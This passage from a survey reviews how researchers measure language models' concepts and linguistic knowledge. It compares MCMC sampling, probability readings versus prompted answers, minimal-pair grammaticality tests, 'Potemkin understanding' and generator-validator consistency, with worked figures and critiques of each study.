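### Building a concept from many small answers

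Some concepts are hard to state in one answer. The colour of a lemon, for example, covers a range of yellows, some more typical than others, which a model leaves out if it names a single shade. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) compared ways of getting the whole range from OpenAI's GPT-4 for chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. They represented each colour as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness.

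With the direct question, the researchers asked the model 500 times for a colour code that matches a lemon. In direct sampling, a computer picks colours at random and the model answers yes or no to whether each one matches. The accepted colours form the estimate. The model no longer has to produce a colour, but most questions produce a rejection, which adds nothing to the estimate. If 1% of colours suit a lemon, 500 questions yield about five accepted colours.

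Markov chain Monte Carlo spends its questions better by starting each one from the last answer:

1. Begin with any colour.
2. Propose another. In 90% of rounds it is a small random step away, and in the rest it can be anywhere.
3. Ask the model which of the two better matches a lemon.
4. Move to the colour it chooses, record it and return to step 2.

The chain soon drifts towards yellow and then wanders around among the yellows. For the recorded colours to show how typical each one is, the model has to choose in a particular way. If $p(x)$ is how strongly it associates colour $x$ with lemons, it must pick the proposed colour $x'$ over the current one with probability

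$$\frac{p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}$$

Suppose there are only two colours, and the model associates yellow with lemons three times as strongly as green. The chain moves from yellow to green a quarter of the time, and from green to yellow three quarters of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally common only if the chain spends three times as long on yellow as on green, so the record reproduces the 3-to-1 ratio without anyone asking the model for it.

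This method would not work with a more decisive model. If the model always chose yellow, the chain would stay there and stop recording green. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 so that the choices would follow the model's own probabilities, but they acknowledge that the method depends on an assumption about how the model responds. They also checked that separate chains settled into the same region, which shows that the chains converged but not that the model chooses by the assumed rule.

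They compared the results with colours that people had chosen with sliders in an earlier study, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The chain came closest to people's choices for four of the six things. For lavender, its distance was 0.81, compared with 1.00 for the direct question. The direct question came closest for strawberry, at 0.80. A third method, in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number of the colour code at a time, came closest for eggshell.

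Even the best of these distances are large. The measure may explain some of this, because it divides the colours into 1,800 bins and a chain of 500 answers must leave most of them empty. Even two samples from the same broad distribution could therefore appear far apart. People also saw the colours, while GPT-4 had only numbers. The study is good evidence that the way of asking changes the apparent concept, but weaker evidence that the chain recovers the true one. Like *Cat, Rat, Meow*, it compares each method with people and doesn't report how well the methods agree with each other.

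Feature verification also builds a concept from many small answers, in this case true-or-false answers about whether a thing has a feature. Suresh and colleagues built their 2025 norms, NOVA, from millions of such answers from models, and used human judgements to decide which models to trust. For this, 556 people judged 10,545 pairs of a thing and a feature, with at least five judgements per pair. They disagreed on roughly 40% of the pairs, so the researchers tested the models on the 6,122 where everyone gave the same answer.

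This test showed that having GPT-4o check each "true" could correct FLAN-T5's overuse of that answer, and that the two models together did better than GPT-4o alone. Without people's answers for comparison, the features FLAN-T5 wrongly marked "true" might have been mistaken for additional knowledge.

The test can't show how many of the added features are right. The researchers measured success by the gap between two rates:

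$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

Here hits are the share of true pairings that the models accept, false alarms are the share of false pairings that they accept, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations. The chosen method scored above 3. A score of 3 could mean 93% hits and 7% false alarms, or 75% hits and 1% false alarms. Because false pairings far outnumber true ones, the share of accepted pairings that are false differs greatly between these two cases. NOVA marks about 700 of some 8,200 features as true of each thing. About four fifths of those marks would be wrong in the first case, and about a tenth in the second.

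The first case seems unlikely because the verified table predicted people's similarity choices much better. But its 86% success rate covers only comparisons on which the two tables disagreed, so it doesn't measure the table's overall accuracy. A table with many wrong features can also still give accurate similarities if similar things have the same errors.

### One set of ratings, two comparisons

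The same answers can lead to different conclusions. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcastic remarks and slang. The ratings covered 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or emotional a sentence was, each answered with a number from 1 to 10.

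The researchers first averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as coordinates, calculated the distances between sentences and correlated the models' distances with people's. With the first prompt, GPT-4's correlations were 0.74 for the averages and 0.63 for the distances, and Mistral 7B's were 0.68 and 0.49. Llama 3.2 3B's correlation was lower for the averages (0.31) than for the distances (0.49), but with a more explicit prompt it was higher for the averages (0.30) than for the distances (0.19).

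Comparing the distances between ratings can reveal disagreements that comparing averages misses. Suppose people rate the sarcasm of three sentences as 2, 2 and 8, and a model rates them as 2, 8 and 2. Both averages are 4, but people rate the first two sentences as equally sarcastic, while the model gives equal ratings to the first and third.

Bollepally and colleagues found that the models reproduced people's average ratings better than the pattern among individual sentences. They conclude that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because both comparisons use the same written ratings and neither uses hidden states.

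Noise could also explain some of that gap. Averaging over 20 sentences removes much of the randomness in a model's answers, but a distance between two sentences includes the randomness in both. Each sentence's human ratings were averaged over about 28 people, while the models apparently rated each sentence once per question and prompt. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), repeated ratings of words with identical prompts correlated at 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4's ratings of sentences are about as reliable, a single set of them couldn't correlate above about 0.92 even with a perfect measure of the same thing. The limit for distances could be lower, and estimating it would require running all 9,600 questions several times.

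## Asking a model versus reading its probabilities

GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same word vary because each is a random draw from probabilities that hardly change between runs. Researchers who can see those probabilities don't have to estimate them from repeated answers. They can even leave out the question and read how probable the model makes a particular word or sentence, which is its string probability. For a sentence $s$ of $N$ tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, usually written as a sum of logarithms:

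$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

### The keys to the cabinet

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" as an example. The next word should be "are", not "is", because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. One can test a model on this rule by giving it the fragment alone and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Another test presents the fragment as the start of a sentence, adds "What word is most likely to come next?" and compares the same two probabilities after the question. The second test uses a metalinguistic prompt, meaning one that calls for a judgement about language.

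A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. But suppose P(are) is 0.40 and P(is) is 0.10 after the fragment, and they are 0.03 and 0.04 after the question, because most of the probability now goes to other ways of starting a reply, such as "The" or a quotation mark. The model then appears to have learned the rule when we compare the probabilities after the fragment, but not when we compare them after the question.

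For a GPT-style model, the second prompt includes most of the first test. At "cabinet", the model computes probabilities for the next word, as it does at every position. The question comes later, so it can't affect this computation. To answer the question, the model has to recover the result several positions later and express it as a reply. It can fail at this even if its prediction at "cabinet" was right.

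Hu and Levy read probabilities in both cases and did not have the models generate replies, so random sampling did not contribute to the differences they found.

### Six models and four tasks

They tested three FLAN-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. There were four tasks:

| Task | Example | Items |
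|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Finish "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | "The archer released the": "arrow" or "interview"? | 395 |
| Sentence judgement | Is "Every child have studied" a good English sentence? | 735 |
| Sentence comparison | Which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"? | the same 735 |

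The last two tasks use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single feature. Many came from BLiMP, a collection with 1,000 computer-generated pairs for each of 67 sentence patterns (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022).

For each task, Hu and Levy used one direct method and three metalinguistic prompts. In word prediction, the simplest prompt put the question first and the fragment last, so the model still had to continue the fragment. The second prompt added an instruction beginning "You are a helpful writing assistant". The third put the fragment first and the question after it, as in the example of the keys.

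The direct method nearly always gave the best results, with a few exceptions such as the smallest FLAN-T5, which predicted words best after the instruction. To see whether the methods agreed on individual items, Hu and Levy calculated how strongly each method favoured the right answer on every item, as a difference between two log probabilities, and correlated these differences across items. (For word prediction they used the log probability of the correct word.) Some combinations of task and prompt gave high correlations, but the correlations generally fell as the prompt moved away from simply continuing the text and as the task moved from predicting words to comparing sentences. Campbell and Fiske would have expected this, since agreement usually falls as methods become less alike.

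Part of the direct method's advantage in sentence judgement comes from the scoring. Under the direct method, a model only had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its partner. With the prompts, it had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the good sentence, and "No" a higher probability than "Yes" for the bad one. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after the good sentence and 0.7 after the bad one has ranked them correctly, but it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Sentence comparison doesn't have this problem. The prompts did better there than in sentence judgement for every model that had scored above chance, but the direct method still generally led.

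The direct method can also make a task harder. In a small test in Mandarin, text-davinci-003 scored about 0.6 on sentence comparison with the direct method and 0.8 with the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may struggle to assign probabilities to a Chinese sentence without any context, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helped. They conclude that a failure on a metalinguistic prompt can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge in question. (They also suggest that string probabilities reflect a model's competence and prompted answers its performance, but researchers dispute whether that distinction applies to models.)

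### Why questions cost weaker models more

Psychologists who study children have a name for the abilities that a task needs besides the one it is meant to measure: task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can say the names themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that extra demands would hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They measured four abilities, each in two ways:

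| Ability | Example | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of digits that follows a pattern | Write the digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Compare the correct answer ($1.50) with the tempting one ($3) |
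| Word prediction | Give the last word of a short passage | Predict it after a question | Predict it after the passage |
| Grammaticality judgement | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs"? | Answer 1 or 2 | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For three of the abilities they measured the gap between the two versions in log odds. If a model gets 90% right in the easier version and 60% in the harder one, the gap is

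$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 2.20 - 0.41 = 1.79$$

For word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap as the difference in the correct word's log probability. Larger models had significantly smaller gaps for every ability except reflective reasoning, where they strongly preferred the tempting answer. The gap also depended on training. When Hu and Frank tested word prediction at ten successive training stages of OLMo 7B, the model's direct score soon levelled off, while its score after a question kept rising. Similarly, on the digit grids, the version with listed answers improved earlier.

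Guessing could explain some of this. A model with no ability will choose correctly between two answers half the time but will almost never write the correct answer, so it will have a large gap without any hidden ability. In reflective reasoning, the smallest model's gap was infinite, which is what the formula gives when a model never writes a correct answer. The digit grids have a similar problem because their easier version also lists the possible answers.

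Grammaticality judgement avoids this problem because both versions offer two choices. But the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families stayed close to chance on the prompt at every size tested. Word prediction gave clearer evidence (p = 0.005), but its direct version is the task the models were trained on. The results fit those of *Cat, Rat, Meow*, in which prompting also underestimated the smallest models the most.

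### Two verdicts on the same sentences

Researchers debated which measure to trust in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked whether each was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammar topics, including the order of adverbs and centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("the artist who the school had expelled"). The team asked each question ten times. The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time respectively, barely better than guessing, and they often changed their answers. Eighty people who judged the same sentences did much better on the ungrammatical ones.

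The models tended to answer "yes". Text-davinci-003 did so 89% of the time. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 95% of the good sentences and 84% of the bad ones, a small difference compared with its bias toward "yes".

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests how well a model handles the phrase "grammatically correct" as well as how well it handles the grammar. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the feature under test, then checked which of the two the model made more probable. With this method, the two davinci models were right on all or nearly all pairs in every topic except centre embedding, where people had also scored only 47%. The less probable a model made a sentence compared with its partner, the fewer people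 had accepted it (surprisal, or negative log probability, correlated with acceptance at −0.74 and −0.67). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites this result as evidence that how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair carries information about grammar that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the instructions that people had received, which were to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in text-davinci-003 but not in text-davinci-002, and both still scored close to chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

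Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that more than half of the sentences were new and that people had judged sentences one at a time. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. They looked for the best possible cut-off in the new data and found that it classified barely more sentences correctly than the models' own answers had:

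| Measure | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a single sentence | 59% | 56% |
| More probable sentence of a pair | near 100% in most topics | near 100% in most topics |
| Best cut-off for single sentences | 60% | 58% |

They also complained that the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" was counted as a correct C. That is a fair criticism of the prompted results, but it doesn't affect the probabilities. Their more serious point is that nobody had asked people to choose within the new pairs, so there is no human score on the same task to compare with the models' near-perfect scores.

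### What else a sentence's probability reflects

The argument about a cut-off depends on what affects a sentence's probability. Length has a large effect. If each word of a ten-word sentence with no errors has a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of $10^{-10}$. A five-word sentence with four such words and one bad error, at 0.001, has a probability of $10^{-7}$, which is a thousand times higher. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability, whether or not its grammar is right.

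A sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to express its meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but a model may well assign the second a higher probability, because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia.

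They model each sentence as a message $m$ that a writer puts into words, usually correctly but with a small chance $\varepsilon$ of an error. A grammatical sentence $s$ then has about the same probability as its message. If $s'$ is the same sentence with one error, the log probabilities are approximately

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

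where $A$ depends mainly on how many different errors the writer could have made. Suppose writers make an error in one sentence out of 100, and there are ten equally likely errors. The version with a particular error is then a thousand times less probable than the correct version. For a common message with a probability of $10^{-6}$, the two versions come out at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. For a rare message they might be $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$. In both pairs the correct version wins easily. But the correct version of the rare message is less probable than the faulty version of the common one, so no cut-off can separate good sentences from bad.

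Minimal pairs help because subtracting one equation from the other removes $\log P(m)$. The two sentences in a pair also have about the same length and mostly the same words. We should therefore expect no cut-off even from a model with perfect grammar, so its absence isn't evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, and that a raw probability is a poor substitute for that judgement.

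Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested their account on some 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, and less so when their meanings were further apart. The team then tried to make single sentences comparable by correcting for length and word frequency. One of the corrected scores is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}) - \log p(w_n)\right]$$

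Here $p(w_n)$ is how common the token is in general, so the score measures how much the earlier words raise each token's probability. This score and the average log probability per token worked best, but neither separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. In matched pairs, uncorrected probability favoured the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The two figures are similar, so correcting for length and frequency may do much of what matching does.

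### What minimal pairs leave in

Few pairs differ only in grammar, because changing a word usually changes the meaning too. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the meaning, since people seldom write about more than one moon.

Different ways of saying the same thing also split the probability between them. Suppose that after "The plumber loosened the nut with a", a model gives "wrench" a probability of 0.30, "hammer" 0.20 and "spanner" 0.15. A researcher who compares only "spanner" and "hammer" will conclude that the model gives the wrong tool a higher probability, although the two names for the right tool add up to 0.45. This problem affects comparisons of concepts but mostly not comparisons of grammar, because a faulty sentence is a slip in one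 particular wording, and the mathematics above treats each wording as a separate message. To read a lizard's features from probabilities, a researcher would have to decide which wordings count as the same feature, as with feature lists.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows how much it can matter when the direct measurement and the prompt are poorly matched. When someone calls a film good, listeners often infer that it isn't excellent. Cho tested small FLAN-T5 and Qwen2 models on this kind of inference, using 60 word pairs such as "good" and "excellent". For the direct measurement, Cho checked whether "The movie is not excellent" was more probable than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The prompts asked the models which conclusion follows.

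Here the prompts mostly gave better results than the direct method, and the correlations between the two were generally only about 0.10 to 0.25. But the two continuations have opposite meanings, and one contains an extra word. A review that calls a film good may well go on to call it excellent, so a low probability for "not excellent" is weak evidence that a model fails to make the inference. In the version with two numbered options, the high prompted scores are also doubtful. The expected answer was always option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" regardless of the content would have scored close to 100%, as some of the Qwen2 models did.

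### Larger and later models

The advantage of the direct method seems to disappear in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,048 minimal pairs, using 21 open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. It used eight prompts, and when a prompt showed both sentences, it averaged the results over the two orders. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with the direct method, and larger ones did better with the prompts. Hu and Levy's finding that reading probabilities usually works at least as well as asking may therefore not hold for current models.

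The two methods still often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, and found a value of about 0.25. If two methods were each right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, and only about a third of the pairs that one method got wrong would also be wrong under the other. Two methods can therefore have the same high accuracy and still find quite different errors in a model.

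A model's answers to questions don't seem to be reports of its own probabilities either. If they were, they should predict its probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The models Song and colleagues tested included some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. They found that a model's answers predicted the probabilities of one of these similar models about as well as its own.

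Asking has also become a better test as models have improved. In September 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, put their original question to GPT-4, using four topics on which earlier models had done poorly. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. ChatGPT had scored close to chance when asked the same question seven months earlier. GPT-4 did better than people only on the grammatical sentences, and it changed its answer slightly more often than they did. The test sentences were already online, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

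The authors still prefer asking, because they see probabilities as numbers for researchers to interpret and not as linguistic behaviour. With many commercial models, asking is the only option. OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities for its chat models when Hu and Levy did their study, and two days before a conference accepted their paper, the company removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen token in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Outside researchers can therefore compare the two methods fully only on models that give them access to the probabilities, which most leading commercial models don't.

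## Defining, producing and judging examples

Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities can still ask it to define a concept, produce an example of it, and judge whether an example fits, and then compare the answers. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

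*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. The title refers to the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues start from the fact that exams ask very few of the questions they could ask. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

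1. People misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. The authors call such a set of questions a keystone.
3. Defining the concept is usually a keystone. We trust that someone who can define a haiku clearly knows what one is.
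4. If a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it, it has misunderstood the concept in a way that people don't.
5. An exam designed for people can't detect such a misunderstanding, so a good mark doesn't show that the model understands.

They also put this formally. An interpretation $f$ of a concept marks every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might hold,

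$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it matches $f^*$ on all of $S$ but not everywhere.

The third step is the weakest. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions without understanding them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not apply it may be failing in the same way as those students.

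The formal version also covers only judgements. Many people could mark sonnets as valid or invalid without a mistake and still be unable to write one. Their $f$ would be correct, so writing a bad sonnet wouldn't show that a person's or a model's $f$ was wrong.

### What the failure rates mean

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They had seven models define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions to be correct. They then gave the models three tasks. In classification, the model decided whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, it wrote an example that met extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

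For concepts that the models had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is not the share of wrong answers. Guessing gives the right answer half the time in a two-choice task, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled. (The LessWrong post halves all three, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were.)

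Averaging the seven models' published rates in each subject, and undoing the doubling, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory had the fewest errors in classification and by far the most in generation. The extra conditions probably explain much of this. One request was for a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed odds and none can gain by changing them. The condition was that one player must take the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. To meet it, the model has to find payoffs for the other player that satisfy an equation:

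$$0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d$$

Payoffs of 8, 1, 2 and 5 for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ would work. Someone who knows exactly what an equilibrium is can still get this wrong, particularly without paper. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation request in game theory, but its classification error rate there was only 18%. Generation had higher task demands, in the sense used in the previous section. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

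For the psychological biases, the classification examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting", and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. Whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, so some of the models' 35% may be reasonable disagreement.

No group of people took the tasks. The paper prints mistakes that its authors picked because people wouldn't normally make them. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is a convincing example, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often people who can define an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one) would fail to write one when asked. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, but found that it improved performance on further questions only modestly. This is decent evidence that the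 models' knowledge was patchy, but it doesn't show that people's knowledge is any less patchy.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also suspect that GPT-4o has some understanding of the rhyme scheme, since it could explain the scheme and recognise its own mistake. They point out that we can't tell from the answers alone why the poem failed to rhyme. The parts of the model that could have produced a rhyme may have been missing or inactive, or something else in the model may have overridden them.

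### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could use a concept in an unusual but consistent way, or use it differently at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each of nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each of its own texts was an example. A model couldn't score well by always answering "yes", because it would contradict itself half the time.

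They doubled these scores too, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means that it disagreed with itself on 32% of its texts, and Claude 3.5's 0.61 means about 31%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 (1.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 (2%). Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

A model that rarely disagrees with itself can still apply concepts incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 got about 24% of the classification questions wrong and failed 52% of the edits. Disagreement may be lower than these error rates partly because a model writing its own examples can stick to clear cases. But in game theory, Claude 3.5 disagreed with itself on 52% of its texts, slightly worse than chance.

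A second procedure used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers, and the researchers counted every unexpected grade as a failure. They describe the failure rate, which averaged 0.62, as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that an unexpected grade means either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and that the rate excludes cases where the model approves its own mistake.

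An unexpected grade can occur without the model misunderstanding the concept. The question may be ambiguous, the model may make an arithmetic mistake, or the answer altered to contain a "subtle error" may still be acceptable. The grader was also told to require "completely correct" reasoning, so a strict grader could reject a sound answer for a minor flaw. The reported figure is also an estimate, because it doubles the observed rate of unexpected grades, 31%, to allow for lucky agreement. Even if every unexpected grade did reveal a misunderstanding, the lower bound would be 31%.

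If both procedures measured how incoherent a model's concepts are, they should at least rank the models similarly. They don't:

| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Unexpected grades for its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 5% | 43% |
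| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

The correlation between the columns is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to conclude much from the minus sign, but if both columns measured the same trait, the correlation should be clearly positive. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, at least one of the procedures is mostly measuring something other than that trait. The LessWrong post asks why reasoning models did so well on the first procedure but no better than other models on the second. One possible answer is that a more capable model is both better at hiding errors and stricter when it grades, and both would raise its rate.

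### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) measures how often language models contradict themselves in this way. It calls the request for an answer the generator query and the request to check that answer the validator query.

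To prevent a model from scoring well by approving everything, the researchers asked it for both a right and a wrong answer in some tasks, and had it choose between two texts in random order in others. Guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, GPT-4 75.8% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Agreement varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 reached 95% on general-knowledge questions but only 52% on a task that required writing in keeping with a persona, such as a gun-control advocate, when the assignment conflicted with the persona's beliefs.

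The team then trained Alpaca on its own answers, keeping only those where generator and validator agreed. They repeated this twice with the improved model's answers. Average agreement across six tasks rose from 65% (with written reasoning allowed on two of them) to 94%, and it also rose for writing styles and question types absent from the training data. Agreement didn't improve when they trained the model on all its answers.

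A model can agree with itself and be wrong both times, and Li and colleagues say plainly that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In their experiments accuracy mostly improved too, but one task shows how the two can separate. The model had to change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the right-hand side became, say, 52:

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
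|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 71% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct solutions | 44% | 63% | 63% | 48% |
| Correct checks | 97% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

By the third round, the model's answers were almost always consistent with each other, but it was solving barely more problems than at the start. This may be because the validator query covered only the arithmetic, so a solution that broke the rule by changing two numbers could still pass. Before training (first column), the model was far better at checking equations than at finding them, so much of its inconsistency probably came from the difficulty of finding a solution rather than confusion about what counted as one.

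Perfect agreement isn't always the right goal either. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. There are seven, and a perfect validator should accept each with a probability near 1. But a generator has to split its probability between them, as with "wrench" and "spanner", so it can't give all seven more than about 0.14 each, even if it makes no mistakes about which gases are noble.

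Newer models still give inconsistent answers, though how inconsistent depends heavily on the test. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on 491 concepts, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When models judged their own examples of a concept, they averaged 0.89 on valid examples and 0.67 on invalid ones, which could mean that they tend to accept examples. In another test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on valid examples but only 0.13 on this test, with a standard error of 0.16, so it may have been doing no better than chance. Some of these failures may come from the rewriting, because if the model left a correct option in by mistake, it would be sensible to choose it.

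The paper also compares models' self-consistency with how many physician-confirmed medical mistakes they repeat. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for performance on standard tests. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a consistent model is reliable.

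### Whether models produce better than they judge

For people, recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models are different because training teaches them to reproduce expert work directly. They claim that a model is worse at judging writing than a person who could write as well as the model does.

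"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version, the models wrote an answer and human raters decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, they picked the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they weren't. The models also made mistakes about their own texts. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

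However, the two versions differ in strictness, because raters would accept many continuations of a conversation but only one option on the list counts as right. And when the models answered questions about their own stories, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own stories almost perfectly.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reports contrary evidence. Its benchmark has 866 questions that call for answers in the manner of English-language writers between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian might have answered in 1922. The researchers took the answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and showed each to the model that had written it, next to a genuine answer from the period. Every reasoning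 model they tested chose the genuine answer more often, at rates from 71% to 84%.

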